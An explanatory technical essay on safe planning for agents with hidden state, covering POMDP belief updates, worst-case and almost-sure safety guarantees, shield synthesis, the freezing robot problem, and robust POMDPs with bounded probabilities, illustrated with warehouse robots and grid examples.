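# Safe planning with hidden state in adversarial or unknown environments, and the assumptions its guarantees need

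## Hidden state, hostile surroundings and what a safety guarantee says

Safe planning under partial observation means choosing actions so that a specified bad event never, or hardly ever, happens when the agent cannot see everything relevant to it. Examples include a car passing a parked van that may hide a pedestrian, a robot with a noisy range sensor, and a computer process that can read only the public variables of the processes around it. The usual mathematical model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Karl Johan Åström described decision processes with incomplete state information in 1965, and operations researchers later gave the model its current name.

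Mathematicians can sometimes prove that such an agent is safe, but only within a model. Whoever writes the model has to decide beforehand what the surroundings can do, and researchers disagree about how much it is fair to assume.

### A robot at a passage

A delivery robot at the edge of a passage between two rows of shelves has to get to the other side. A cart may be hidden from the robot's camera behind the left-hand shelf, and it may roll through the passage at any moment. Once it has rolled through, it does not come back. The robot has two actions, wait and cross. Crossing takes one time step, and the robot collides if the cart is in the passage or rolls into it during that step.

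A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. Here it specifies where the robot is and whether the cart is behind the shelf, in the passage or gone (a cart that was never there counts as gone). An *observation* is what the robot sees of the state. The camera covers only the passage, so the observation is either "cart" or "clear", and "clear" could mean that the cart is behind the shelf or that it is gone. The *environment* is everything the robot does not control, which includes the cart, whoever may be pushing it, and the camera's quirks.

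A *policy* is a rule that picks the next action from the history of observations and actions. It has to pick the same action after any two histories that look the same to the robot, and this condition causes most of the difficulty in the subject. A robot that could see everything would cross when the cart is gone and wait when it is behind the shelf, but a robot that can't tell which is true has to take the same action in both cases.

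The robot can still keep track of what is possible and how likely it is. Its *belief* is a probability distribution over the states, given everything observed so far. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, give the standard rule for updating it. After action a and observation z, the new belief in a state s′ that fits z is

b′(s′) = Σₛ b(s) · P(s, a, s′) / P(b, a, z)

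and the new belief in any state that does not fit z is zero. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The denominator is the total probability of seeing z, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that a cart is behind the shelf, and a cart that is there rolls out with probability 0.2 in each step. The robot waits one step and sees "clear". The case where the cart is there now has weight 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the case where it is gone keeps weight 0.5. Dividing 0.4 by the total of 0.9 gives a belief of about 0.44 that a cart is there. After 14 clear looks in a row, the belief is about 0.04.

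The *belief support* is the set of states that remain possible, regardless of their probability. After one clear look or a thousand, it still contains both "behind the shelf" and "gone", because the cart could have stayed put every time, however improbable that is. The support shrinks only if the robot sees the cart roll through, and one step later the only state left is "gone".

### Chance, fixed facts and choices

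Besides hidden state, an agent may be uncertain about the effects of its own actions, how others might respond, and its model of how the world works, according to an interview on the website of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). For a safety proof, it helps to ask what determines each unknown.

What happens next may depend on chance with known odds. The cart on a slightly sloping floor rolls out with probability 0.2, and nobody chooses when. Given the current belief, the cart's past behaviour doesn't help predict the next step.

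The robot may instead not know some fixed fact. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a delivery drone with a dented blade. The dent makes the drone drift with an unknown probability that stays the same from one flight to the next. An agent can in principle learn such a fact by observation. It can also treat the fact as part of the hidden state, as the robot does with whether there is a cart, but then someone has to supply the starting probabilities, often without good grounds.

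The remaining possibility is that another agent makes choices, such as a worker who decides when to push the cart into the passage. The worker may be able to see the robot and respond to it. A fixed probability doesn't describe this well, because a worker who has learned that the robot crosses after 14 clear looks may behave differently on the fifteenth.

The wind acting on the drone, which Bovy and colleagues also describe, does not fit neatly under any of these headings. Wind makes no choices, but its effect changes over time and can be forecast only to within a margin. They model it as a player called "nature", who at every step picks the probabilities within that margin that are worst for the drone. For the dented blade, nature must pick once and keep that choice.

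Throughout the field, a proof is called "adversarial" when it covers the worst choice open to the environment, whether or not anyone is hostile. The chapter *Sequential Decision Theory* in LaValle's textbook *Planning Algorithms* contrasts plans guaranteed to work "in spite of nature" with plans that do best on average over many runs. An adversarial guarantee needs a single policy that meets the requirement for every permitted behaviour of the environment. The designer commits to the policy first, and the worst case is then chosen with full knowledge of it.

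Worst-case analysis may also assume an adversary that sees more than any real opponent would. Chatterjee and Doyen (2011), in *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games*, study games in which both sides see only part of the state, and they point out that letting the opponent see all of it is a conservative simplification. A policy that wins against an all-seeing opponent also wins against one that sees less, but an agent that cannot beat the all-seeing opponent may still be safe among ordinary people.

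A worst-case guarantee also has to limit what the environment can do, because its worst choice is defined only once the possible choices are specified. If a cart could appear anywhere in the building instantly, no policy could guarantee safety, not even standing still.

### Three strengths of guarantee

A *safety property* is a requirement that a stated bad event never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, defined this formally for systems whose behaviour is an infinite sequence of states. A property P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite initial part after which no continuation can satisfy P. The bad event therefore cannot be undone, and it happens at an identifiable point in the run, as Lamport (2019) also notes in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*.

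"The robot never collides" is a safety property. "The robot eventually gets across" is what Alpern and Schneider call a *liveness* property, because however long the robot has waited, it may still get across later. "The robot gets across within 20 steps" is a safety property again, because any failure would be certain by step 20. A robot that waits at the passage forever never collides, so proving that a robot avoids collisions does not show that it will get across. Junges and colleagues, like many others, therefore look for a policy that both avoids the bad states and reaches a goal.

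A guarantee also has a strength. Write σ for the agent's policy, π for the behaviour of the environment and W for the set of runs that meet the requirement. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, measure a policy by its worst case over everything the environment may do:

Val(σ) = inf over π of Pr(W | σ, π)

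- A *sure* guarantee: every run that can occur under σ, whatever π is, lies in W.
- An *almost-sure* guarantee: Val(σ) = 1.
- A *quantitative* guarantee: Val(σ) ≥ p for some stated p, such as 0.99.

Sure and almost-sure guarantees differ when the task is to reach a goal. Suppose the robot starts out certain that a cart is behind the shelf. It waits for the cart to pass, then crosses. The probability that the cart is still there after n steps is 0.8ⁿ, which tends to zero, so the robot gets across with probability 1. This guarantee is almost-sure but not sure, because there is a possible run in which the cart never moves and the robot waits forever. Now suppose a worker, rather than the slope, determines when the cart moves. The worker may never push it, so even the almost-sure guarantee no longer holds.

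Chatterjee and Doyen note that almost-sure and sure winning coincide for safety objectives. By definition, a safety violation happens after finitely many steps, and in a model with finitely many states and actions, any finite sequence of possible steps has a probability above zero. So if any possible run ends in a collision, the probability of collision is above zero and the almost-sure guarantee fails too.

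A guarantee of this strength therefore does not depend on the exact probabilities. Junges and colleagues prove that if two beliefs have the same support, either both allow an almost-sure guarantee or neither does. At the passage, "behind the shelf" stays in the support however long the camera shows "clear", so crossing is not allowed until the cart has gone by. This holds whether the cart moves randomly or an adversary controls it. Junges and colleagues use this principle to build a *shield*, which blocks any action that could lead to a belief support from which the guarantee is no longer attainable. The designer need not know whether the cart rolls out with probability 0.2 or 0.002, but must correctly identify which events have probability zero, which is a strong assumption.

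A quantitative guarantee is more permissive, but it depends on the probabilities in the model. If the robot crosses after 14 clear looks, the risk of collision at the moment of crossing is about 0.04 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. Before the first look, the risk is 0.5 × 0.8¹⁴ × 0.2, or about 0.4 percent, because in many runs the robot sees the cart in time. Both figures meet a limit of 1 percent. But if the shelf hides a cart 95 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, the risk at the moment of crossing after the same 14 looks is about 9 percent.

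### How long the promise runs

A guarantee over a *finite horizon* covers a stated number of steps, while one over an *unlimited horizon* covers the whole future. The difference is large for a quantitative guarantee but slight for a shield, because a policy that never takes a risky step can continue that way indefinitely. A robot that accepts an independent 1 percent risk of harm at each crossing has about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100 crossings unharmed, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through 1,000.

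*Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) proves a general form of this. In a POMDP with n states where the smallest non-zero probability is η, if the policy never leads to a state from which the agent could stay safe with probability 1, the agent fails with probability at least ηⁿ in every stretch of n steps. The chance of surviving k such stretches is at most (1 − ηⁿ)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows. So an agent has a positive chance of staying safe forever only if it has a positive chance of reaching a state from which it can stay safe with probability 1.

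The horizon also affects which safety questions an algorithm can answer. With a finite horizon and known probabilities, a computer can in principle try every deterministic policy, since there are finitely many. Chatterjee and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that over an unlimited horizon no algorithm can determine for every POMDP whether some policy stays safe with at least a given probability. An algorithm can determine whether some policy meets the stricter requirement of staying safe with probability 1, though the time it needs may grow exponentially with the size of the model.

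### From the model to the world

Everything so far is mathematics about a model of a passage. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of 104 papers on cars, robots and other machines under computer control, set out how such a result reaches an actual machine. They use four ingredients: the real system w, the conditions e in which it operates, the model m, and the materials x from the design stage, such as training data. An *abstract guarantee* Ĝ is a property of the model and the design materials. An *operational guarantee* G is a property of the real system in its real conditions. An *assumption* A is a statement about all four together, and

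(m, x satisfy Ĝ) and (w, e, m, x satisfy A) ⇒ (w, e satisfy G).

For the robot, Ĝ might be the claim that a policy of waiting for the cart to pass and then crossing never leads to a collision in the model. G is the claim that this robot does not hit a cart in this warehouse. Inferring G from Ĝ requires at least four assumptions: the camera detects every cart in the passage, there is at most one cart, a cart that has passed does not return, and the robot's crossing takes no longer than one step of the model.

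Now suppose a second cart arrives. The theorem is still true of the model, but it no longer applies to the warehouse, because the warehouse doesn't meet one of its conditions. The robot may still avoid a crash, since the second cart may stay put all day. But the theorem no longer gives us a reason to be confident of that, and nothing in the mathematics shows that the condition has failed.

Li and colleagues require an assumption to be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could show it to be wrong. They rejected statements that rule nothing out, such as "the environment behaves reasonably". They loosely call an assumption a "necessary condition" for a guarantee, but a robot can be safe by luck with half its assumptions broken. In the formula, the assumption is sufficient when combined with the proof. A harder problem is justifying the implication itself. It holds only if A covers every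 relevant way the warehouse could differ from the model, and no theorem about the model can show that the list is complete.

There are broadly five views on what A may reasonably contain. The first treats the environment as a bounded adversary that can make any move a stated set of rules allows, and requires a policy that withstands all such moves. The second gives the environment probabilities, which are either exact, as in a POMDP, or known only to lie in a given set, as in a *robust POMDP*, where the proof assumes the worst case in that set. The third writes the environment's obligations into a contract, and requires the agent to meet its own obligations only while the environment meets its side. The fourth learns about the environment and draws assumptions from data. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024), for example, combines belief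 supports with statistically derived regions around the predicted positions of other moving agents. Finally, sceptics doubt that any such list of assumptions can cover an open environment, where people, programs and events that nobody thought to model keep appearing.

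## Treating the environment as an adversary bound by known rules

A designer who treats the environment as a bounded adversary must list the moves it can make. For the worker who pushes the warehouse cart, the list might be to leave the cart where it is or push it into the passage. The designer doesn't have to estimate how often the worker pushes, or judge whether the worker is careful, distracted or trying to cause a crash. A policy that avoids a collision under every sequence of listed moves will avoid one with any of these workers.

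A worst-case proof holds for every probability distribution over the listed moves, even when harmful moves come in clusters. An estimate that a pedestrian steps into the road once in a thousand passes usually assumes that the passes are independent, which is false outside a school when classes end. A worst-case proof covers even the run in which somebody steps out every time. A guarantee that the robot never fails doesn't depend on what the opponent knows, because even an opponent who sees nothing might make the most damaging moves by chance.

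### Origins in control engineering and games

Control engineers were working on this by 1971, when Dimitri Bertsekas and Ian Rhodes published *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*. They asked when a controller can keep a machine inside a "target tube", a sequence of permitted regions, one for each time step. The controller doesn't know the disturbances acting on the machine, the measurement errors, or the starting state. It knows only that each lies in a given set, and it must keep the machine inside the tube under the worst combination of the three.

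Computer scientists came to the problem by studying games. Reif (1979), in *Universal games of incomplete information*, studied two-player games in which either player may hide parts of the position from the other, like the cards in a hand. In the journal version, *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* (1984), he showed that the hardest of these games take doubly exponential time to solve. Chatterjee and Doyen, in *The Complexity of Partial-Observation Parity Games*, distinguish such games from "one-sided" ones, in which only one player has a partial view. Most work on safe agents uses the one-sided kind and lets the environment see everything.

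Reif's treatment of safety replaces a game that has hidden information with a larger game that has none. Each position in the larger game is the set of original positions that the player considers possible. The player always knows this set, called the belief support, because it depends only on what the player has seen and done. The rest of this approach uses the same idea, which *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007) extends from safety to other objectives.

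### The algorithm

The agent updates its support after each step. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, give the rule. If the support is B, the agent takes action a and then observes z, the new support is

B′ = { s′ : P(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z | s′) > 0 }

where O(z | s′) is the probability of observing z in state s′. The rule uses the probabilities only to check whether they are zero. A state belongs to the new support if the agent could have got there from some state in the old one and if the observation is possible there.

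Before the agent sets out, a computer determines which supports are safe to be in:

1. Start with a list of every support that contains no bad state.
2. For each support B on the list and each action a, work out every support that could follow, one for each observation the agent might make. Allow a in B only if all of them are on the list.
3. Delete every support that has no allowed action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a pass deletes nothing.

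On the first pass, step 2 only checks that no state in B has a bad successor. Later passes find traps, which are states from which the agent can never recover. For example, a car that is 40 metres from a wall and needs 60 metres to stop has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. The first pass deletes the situation one step before the wall, the next pass deletes the one before that, and the deletions continue backwards until they reach situations in which the driver can still brake in time.

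The procedure always ends because there are finitely many supports and each pass except the last removes at least one. From any surviving support, the agent has an action that leads to a surviving support whatever the environment does, so it can avoid the bad event indefinitely. If pass k deletes a support, then for any policy the agent follows from there, some sequence of listed moves causes the bad event within k steps. So the algorithm finds a safe policy whenever one exists, and it rules out an action only when that action could lead to harm under the listed moves.

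### Five cells

Suppose an obstacle occupies one of five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5, and moves at most one cell per step. A robot waits beside the row, where the obstacle cannot reach it, and its task is to cross at cell 3. Crossing takes one step, and the robot collides if the obstacle is in cell 3 at the end of that step.

| The robot has just seen the obstacle in | Possible cells one step later | May the robot cross now? |
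|---|---|---|
| cell 1 | 1, 2 | yes |
| cell 2 | 1, 2, 3 | no |
| cell 3 | 2, 3, 4 | no |
| cell 4 | 3, 4, 5 | no |
| cell 5 | 4, 5 | yes |

If the robot has just seen the obstacle in cell 1, it may cross at once. If it waits one step without seeing the obstacle again, the support grows to {1, 2}. After another step, the obstacle could be anywhere in {1, 2, 3}, so the robot may no longer cross, even if the obstacle hasn't moved.

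A sensor can renew the robot's permission to cross without locating the obstacle. If a camera shows that cells 2, 3 and 4 are empty, the obstacle must be in cell 1 or cell 5. It can't reach cell 3 in one step from either, so the robot may cross. A camera that covers only cell 3 can't renew the permission, because even when cell 3 is empty, the obstacle could be one step away in cell 2 or cell 4.

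To see why the algorithm needs more than one pass, suppose that the robot first has to roll down a ramp, which takes one step, and cannot stop on it. Starting down the ramp is immediately safe because the robot is not yet in cell 3. But if the obstacle is in cell 1 when the robot starts, it may be in cell 2 when the robot is on the ramp and in cell 3 when the robot arrives there. The first pass finds that a robot on the ramp has no safe action if the obstacle may be in cell 2, and deletes that support. The second pass then removes starting down the ramp from the allowed actions, because it can lead to the deleted support. With the ramp, the robot can never cross, even if it sees all five cells perfectly.

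All of this depends on the obstacle's speed limit. If the obstacle could move two cells per step, it could reach cell 3 from anywhere in the row, so no sighting would make it safe to cross, even without the ramp.

### Why the number of supports explodes

A set of n states has 2ⁿ subsets. A support can't be empty, since the agent must be in some state, so there are at most 2ⁿ − 1 supports. This bound is 31 for five states, about a million for 20, and about 10¹⁵ for 50. Dimitrova (2013), in *Synthesis and Control of Infinite-State Systems with Partial Observability*, traces this exponential complexity back to Reif and attributes it to the need to track every state that is still possible.

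If the robot's only information about the obstacle is an occasional sighting of its exact cell, only 13 of the 31 supports can occur, because the support is a single cell just after a sighting and then widens in both directions.

An algorithm can also save memory by storing only the largest safe sets. If the agent can stay safe knowing only that the state lies in some set, it can also stay safe when it knows the state lies in a smaller part of that set. The largest safe sets form an *antichain*, a collection in which no set contains another. In the five-cell example, the supports that permit crossing are {1}, {5} and {1, 5}, so storing {1, 5} is enough. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* gives an algorithm that works directly on antichains and avoids building the full game, and the tool *Alpaga* (2009) uses the same representation to compute strategies. In the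 worst case, the number of sets to store is still exponential.

### Shields

The algorithm leaves a list of allowed actions for each surviving support, usually with more than one action. A shield enforces this list and leaves the choice among the allowed actions to something else, such as a *reinforcement learning* program. Such a program tries actions and adjusts its policy according to the rewards it receives, so without protection it discovers that an action is dangerous by taking it.

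In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) put shields around several such programs and tested them in six small grid worlds, with tasks such as crossing a maze of invisible traps or getting past a faster robot. With one standard learning method, unshielded agents broke the safety requirement 3,153 times in 5,000 training episodes, averaged over the six tasks, and another 1,023 times after training. Shielded agents never broke it. The shield already had the possible transitions of the models used in the simulations, so this result confirms that the theorem and the software work, but it is no evidence that a real building would fit the model.

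Telling the agent its belief support without blocking any actions did not make it safe. The support summarises what has happened so far, whereas a shield also accounts for what could happen next.

A shield that only avoids bad states may block every action and leave the agent stuck, as Carr and colleagues point out. They therefore compute shields for a *reach-avoid* requirement, under which the agent must never enter a bad state and must reach a goal with probability 1. This keeps the agent out of dead ends, situations from which it can no longer be sure of reaching the goal, but it could still go in circles forever. To rule that out, they require the learning program to be *fair*, meaning that if it returns to the same situation infinitely often, it tries each allowed action there infinitely often. The agent then reaches the goal with probability 1, but the guarantee sets no time limit.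 In the task with the faster robot, a shielded agent that picked allowed actions at random reached the exit in only 8 percent of attempts, compared with about 1 percent without a shield.

### Possible transitions are enough

A shield does not depend on exact probabilities, but it does depend on which transitions are possible. Carr and colleagues loosen even that condition for requirements that only exclude bad states. The designer's model may contain transitions that never occur in reality, as long as it contains all those that do:

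P(s, a, s′) > 0 in reality ⇒ P′(s, a, s′) > 0 in the model.

An unnecessary entry on the list of moves makes the robot miss opportunities, but a missing entry can invalidate the safety guarantee. If the designer of the five-cell system wrongly believes that the obstacle can move two cells per step, the robot never collides but also never crosses. If the designer wrongly believes that the obstacle cannot move, the robot crosses whenever the obstacle was last seen outside cell 3 and may eventually hit it.

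When the agent must also reach a goal (a reach-avoid requirement), however, Carr and colleagues need the model's set of possible transitions to be exactly right. Otherwise, a shield might send the agent towards a door that has a small probability of opening in the model but never opens in the real building.

The result is useful in practice because it is often easier to find out what can happen than how often it happens. For example, a vehicle's data sheet lists its top speed but not how often its driver will swerve.

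### Making shields fit larger problems

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) adds shields to POMCP, a planner that chooses each action by simulating many possible futures during operation. The shield removes unsafe branches from the search. Some variants split the model into parts and compute a shield for each. In experiments on large models, the shielded planners met the safety requirement, while the unshielded planner did not. The shields added very little running time.

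Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu also split the problem into parts. For example, they divide a grid into quadrants and compute a shield for each quadrant plus the cells one step outside it. During operation, the agent may take an action only if every local shield allows it. This is as safe as a single shield for the whole grid if every state belongs to at least one part and each part allows for every starting state within it.

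The largest model for which they computed a single shield had 10,368 states, and the largest one with a stated size that they handled in parts had 49,235, about five times as many. They report no total for one bigger grid, because the computation for the whole model ran out of time. These published sizes support a smaller claim than theirs, which is that the resulting environments are two orders of magnitude larger than those other methods can handle. During training, agents with combined shields completed 75 percent of their runs successfully, compared with 90 percent for agents with a single shield. Both groups reached 95 percent afterwards, and neither broke the safety requirement.

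A more radical way to split the problem is to separate what is dangerous from what is hidden. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policies for Factored Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, do this for games that contain chance, hidden state and an opponent who sees everything. They describe each state by three features:

- xʳ, which affects the agent's reward and which the agent sees only in part
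- xˢ, which affects safety and which the agent sees fully
- y, which describes the agent's relation to the opponent and which the agent also sees fully

One of the paper's examples is a delivery drone that must stay within sight of a balloon without hitting it. The drone cannot tell where in the city it is (xʳ), but it can always see where the balloon is relative to itself (y). This example has no xˢ.

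The method needs two assumptions. *Reward separability* means the opponent's moves affect only y, and rewards do not depend on y. For example, the balloon can drift away from the drone, but it cannot change how far the drone is from its delivery address. *Safety separability* means that whether a state is bad depends only on xˢ and y, so the agent sees everything that affects its safety.

The calculation then has two stages. The first leaves out xʳ and solves a game in which nothing is hidden, which yields every action that is safe against all the opponent's moves. The second leaves out the opponent and looks for the policy with the highest reward that uses only those actions. On a grid 25 cells wide, the safety game had 48 states and took less than a second to solve, while the reward problem had about 165,000 states and took 51 minutes. The researchers also tried solving the whole problem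 at once, with the opponent replaced by one that moved at random, but the computation ran out of time.

In another example, a small robot modelled on NASA's Mars helicopter must never run out of charge, while an opponent decides every five steps which of two charging stations works. A full battery lasts five steps. One rock that might be worth sampling is three steps from the station, so the round trip takes six steps and the safe policy rules it out, whatever the rock may be worth.

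Carr and colleagues call these assumptions strong in general, but justify them with realistic examples and the lack of any other method for the problem. Safety separability, the more restrictive of the two, limits the method to problems where safety does not depend on the hidden state. In their driving example, the car cannot see distant traffic lights, but its laser scanner always shows the pedestrian's relative position. A pedestrian hidden behind a parked van would break the assumption, because safety would then depend on something the car cannot see.

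### Three things the designer must get right

In the exact version of the algorithm, the guarantee depends on the same three sets that Bertsekas and Rhodes took as given.

*The list of moves must be complete.* It must include everything the environment can do in each state and everything the agent's actions can cause. The five-cell example, like the warehouse passage, assumes a single obstacle and a one-step crossing. It also assumes, without stating it, that the obstacle never enters the row from the side.

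*The initial set must contain the true state.* If the robot is told that the obstacle starts in cell 1 when it is in cell 4, the robot may cross immediately, just as the obstacle moves into cell 3. A cautious designer can start with all five cells in the support, which is always correct, and let observations narrow it down.

*The sensors must be truthful*, meaning that a sensor never produces a reading that the model treats as impossible in the current state. This requirement is demanding, because a reading rules out a state only if it could never occur there. If the camera that covers cells 2, 3 and 4 can miss an obstacle even once in a million looks, a "clear" reading is possible wherever the obstacle is, so it no longer removes any cell from the support.

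The designer can recover some of this by assuming a limit on the camera's errors. If the camera never misses the same obstacle twice in a row and the robot looks twice before each step, two clear looks again leave only cells 1 and 5. But someone also has to justify that limit, and fog could easily make the camera miss an obstacle both times.

When the goal is to avoid bad states, a designer in doubt can add extra moves, starting states or possible misreadings to the three sets, and the theorem will still hold. However, each addition enlarges the supports and leaves the agent fewer allowed actions.

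### The robot that never moves

Once an agent's surroundings are complicated enough, its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe and the agent stops, even though a usable path typically exists. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the "freezing robot problem" in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), which is about robots that travel through crowds.

Worst-case assumptions can quickly leave a robot with almost nowhere safe to go. A person who walks at up to 1.5 metres per second can be anywhere within 4.5 metres after three seconds, an area of about 64 square metres. If a public square contains one person for every 20 square metres, these areas cover almost all the ground, so a robot that needs three seconds to reach a new position can rely on almost none being free.

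Some of the caution comes from poor information, which designers can improve. In *Strategy Synthesis in POMDPs via Game-Based Abstractions*, Winterer, Junges and colleagues (2017) simplify a planning problem by letting an imaginary opponent choose where a hidden obstacle is at every step. In the crudest version, the opponent may pick any position consistent with what the robot currently sees, so the obstacle can jump between hidden positions. Recording in the model where the robot last saw the obstacle, or adding cameras, leaves the opponent fewer positions to choose from and so allows stronger guarantees.

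*Abstractions and sensor design in partial-information, reactive controller synthesis* (Fu, Dimitrova and Topcu, 2014) turns this into a design method. Its algorithm looks for a controller that uses only the available sensors and is safe against every behaviour of the environment. If there is none, the algorithm checks whether a controller with complete information would succeed. If so, the distinctions that controller relies on indicate what new sensors would have to measure.

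The agent can also act to gain information. In the task with the faster robot, the agent can see only two cells in each direction, but it can use a step to scan the whole grid. In one run that Carr and colleagues (2022) illustrate, the shield blocked the moves south and east because the other robot might have been there. The agent then scanned, which narrowed down where the other robot could be.

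None of this fully answers Trautman and Krause, who argued that uncertainty about individual people has little to do with the problem. In a dense crowd, a robot might know exactly where everyone is about to walk and still find no gap, because people normally make room for one another as they approach. Trautman and Krause therefore used a statistical model, fitted to recordings of pedestrians, in which people and the robot jointly avoid collisions.

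A defender of the worst-case view can reply that the algorithm deletes a support only when the listed moves include one that leads to harm, so if the robot freezes, it is right to do so given the list. The designer can shorten the list, for instance by assuming that nobody walks into a slow robot in plain view. I think this reply is mathematically correct, but the designer then needs evidence about how pedestrians behave around robots to justify what the list leaves out.

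Waiting is also not always harmless. A robot beside a row of cells can wait indefinitely, but a car that stops on a motorway to avoid a crash may cause one. The algorithm handles this correctly if the model counts being hit from behind as a bad event, because it then checks stopping like any other action. It may find that no action is safe, in which case the car should not have joined the motorway under those assumptions.

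The remaining complaint is that a shield treats all possible harm alike. In the task with the faster robot, Carr and colleagues (2022) found that the shield blocked moves that were very unlikely to lead to a collision, and that unshielded agents that made those moves rarely collided as a result. Where a bad event is unfortunate but not critical, they suggest phasing the shield out after the agent has learned from it. When the shield was phased out gradually, agents broke the requirement 27 times during training and 5 times afterwards, compared with 1,867 and 502 times when it was switched off suddenly. Phasing out the shield gives up the guarantee, however, and a designer who has only a list of possible moves cannot calculate how much risk this adds.

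## Giving the environment probabilities, exact or bounded

A designer who has probabilities as well as a list of moves can calculate such a risk. Suppose the robot beside the five cells saw the obstacle in cell 1, waited one step without looking again, and now wants to cross at cell 3. By the end of the crossing, two steps after the sighting, the obstacle could have reached cell 3, so a shield blocks the crossing. Now suppose the designer knows that the obstacle moves right with probability 0.2 in each step and otherwise stays where it is. It reaches cell 3 only if it moves right twice in a row, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the designer accepts a collision risk of up to 0.05 per crossing, the robot may cross.

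The main argument for this approach is that a machine that refuses to risk even very unlikely worst cases is often useless. For example, if a camera could miss the obstacle even once in a million looks, a worst-case shield that relies on it never lets the robot cross. To get the robot moving, the designer has to leave the miss off the list of possible outcomes, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero. Defenders of probabilities would rather state the one-in-a-million figure so that others can check it.

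Probabilities also let a planner compare dangers. When a shield has no action left to allow, as may happen to the car on the motorway, the planner can still pick the least risky action.

### From a noisy picture to a number

A POMDP is a tuple (S, A, Z, P, O, R, b₀):

- S, A and Z are finite sets of states, actions and observations.
- P and O give the transition probabilities P(s, a, s′) and the observation probabilities O(z | s′), as before.
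- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- b₀ is the belief at the start.

A planner searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. To express safety as a reward, the designer can give a reward of 1 at the end of a run without a collision and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then the probability of staying safe.

The belief update at the warehouse passage assumed that each state produces only one observation. With a noisy sensor, the agent also has to weigh each state by how well it explains the reading:

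b′(s′) = O(z | s′) · Σₛ P(s, a, s′) · b(s) / N

Before the agent looks, the sum predicts where the obstacle will be. O(z | s′) then corrects the prediction, and dividing by N makes the beliefs add up to 1 again.

For example, suppose the camera that covers cells 2, 3 and 4 misses an obstacle there 1 percent of the time and never reports one that doesn't exist. Before the picture arrives, the robot gives each of the five cells a probability of 0.2. The picture shows no obstacle. Cells 1 and 5 keep their weight of 0.2, while each covered cell drops to 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. Dividing the weights by their sum, 0.406, gives a new belief of about 0.493 for each end cell and about 0.005 for each covered cell.

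If the robot crosses now, it collides when the obstacle is in cell 2 and moves right, or is in cell 3 and stays there. The risk is 0.005 × 0.2 + 0.005 × 0.8, or about half a percent. A shield would still forbid the crossing because all five cells remain possible.

A second clear picture would lower the risk much further, but only if the camera's misses are independent. The designer can account for fog by adding it to the state, but then has to give its probability.

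Bovy and colleagues (2024) show that a designer can model noisy sensors by making the sensor reading part of the state, so that each enlarged state produces exactly one observation. The results on robust POMDPs below therefore cover uncertain sensors as well as uncertain movement.

### Small risks add up

Limiting the risk of each crossing does not limit the total risk. Over 20 independent crossings, each with a 0.04 chance of collision, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56 percent. To keep the total below 5 percent over those 20 crossings, the designer would have to limit the risk of each to about 0.26 percent.

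If we don't assume the crossings are independent, a collision risk of 0.04 per crossing implies only that the chance of at least one collision in 20 crossings is at most 20 × 0.04, or 80 percent.

### When the designer knows only a range

The 0.2 also has to be justified, and data usually support only a range. Suppose the designer knows that the probability of moving right is between 0.1 and 0.3. The risk of crossing two steps after the sighting is then between 0.01 and 0.09. A risk limit of 0.05 permits the crossing if the probability of moving right is exactly 0.2 but forbids it if that probability could be 0.3. Over 20 crossings, the chance of at least one collision could be from 18 to 85 percent.

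A robust POMDP replaces the single set of transition probabilities with an *uncertainty set*, which contains every combination of probabilities that the designer considers possible. Nature, the imaginary player from the drone example, picks the combination that is worst for the agent. If σ is the agent's policy and π is nature's, the best value that the agent can guarantee is

V* = sup over σ of inf over π of E[total reward | σ, π]

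This combines the two approaches by leaving what happens at each step to chance but assuming the worst probabilities in the set. The guarantee no longer depends on the exact probabilities, but it does require the true ones to lie in the set.

The range of probabilities makes no difference to a shield that only avoids bad states, as long as the uncertainty set is *graph-preserving*, meaning that the same transitions are possible under every combination of probabilities in the set.

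### Rectangularity

The two moves in the example start from different cells, so they may have different probabilities. Suppose a fan beside the row blows on either cell 1 or cell 2, and the designer doesn't know which. The obstacle moves right with probability 0.3 from the cell the fan blows on and with probability 0.1 from the other. In both cases, the obstacle reaches cell 3 in two steps with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so the robot may cross.

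Many algorithms can't represent this connection between the cells. They require a *rectangular* uncertainty set, which means that nature chooses independently for each state and action:

U = the product of U(s, a) over all states s and actions a

U(s, a) contains the probabilities that nature may choose when the agent takes action a in state s. A rectangular model of the fan allows a probability of 0.3 in both cells at once, although no position of the fan produces this. The calculated risk therefore rises to 0.09, so the robot has to wait.

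Rectangularity is popular because it simplifies computation by letting a planner find the worst probabilities for one state and action without considering the others. It is also cautious, since a rectangular set that contains every real combination can err only by including extra ones. The agent may therefore turn down actions because of combinations that could never occur.

### May nature change its mind?

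So far, the fan has stayed where it was. If it can turn between steps, it may blow on cell 1 while the obstacle is there and then on cell 2 once the obstacle has moved. The risk is now 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, although the possible positions of the fan are the same as before. The guarantee therefore depends on both the uncertainty set and whether nature chooses from it once or may choose again, so the designer has to specify both.

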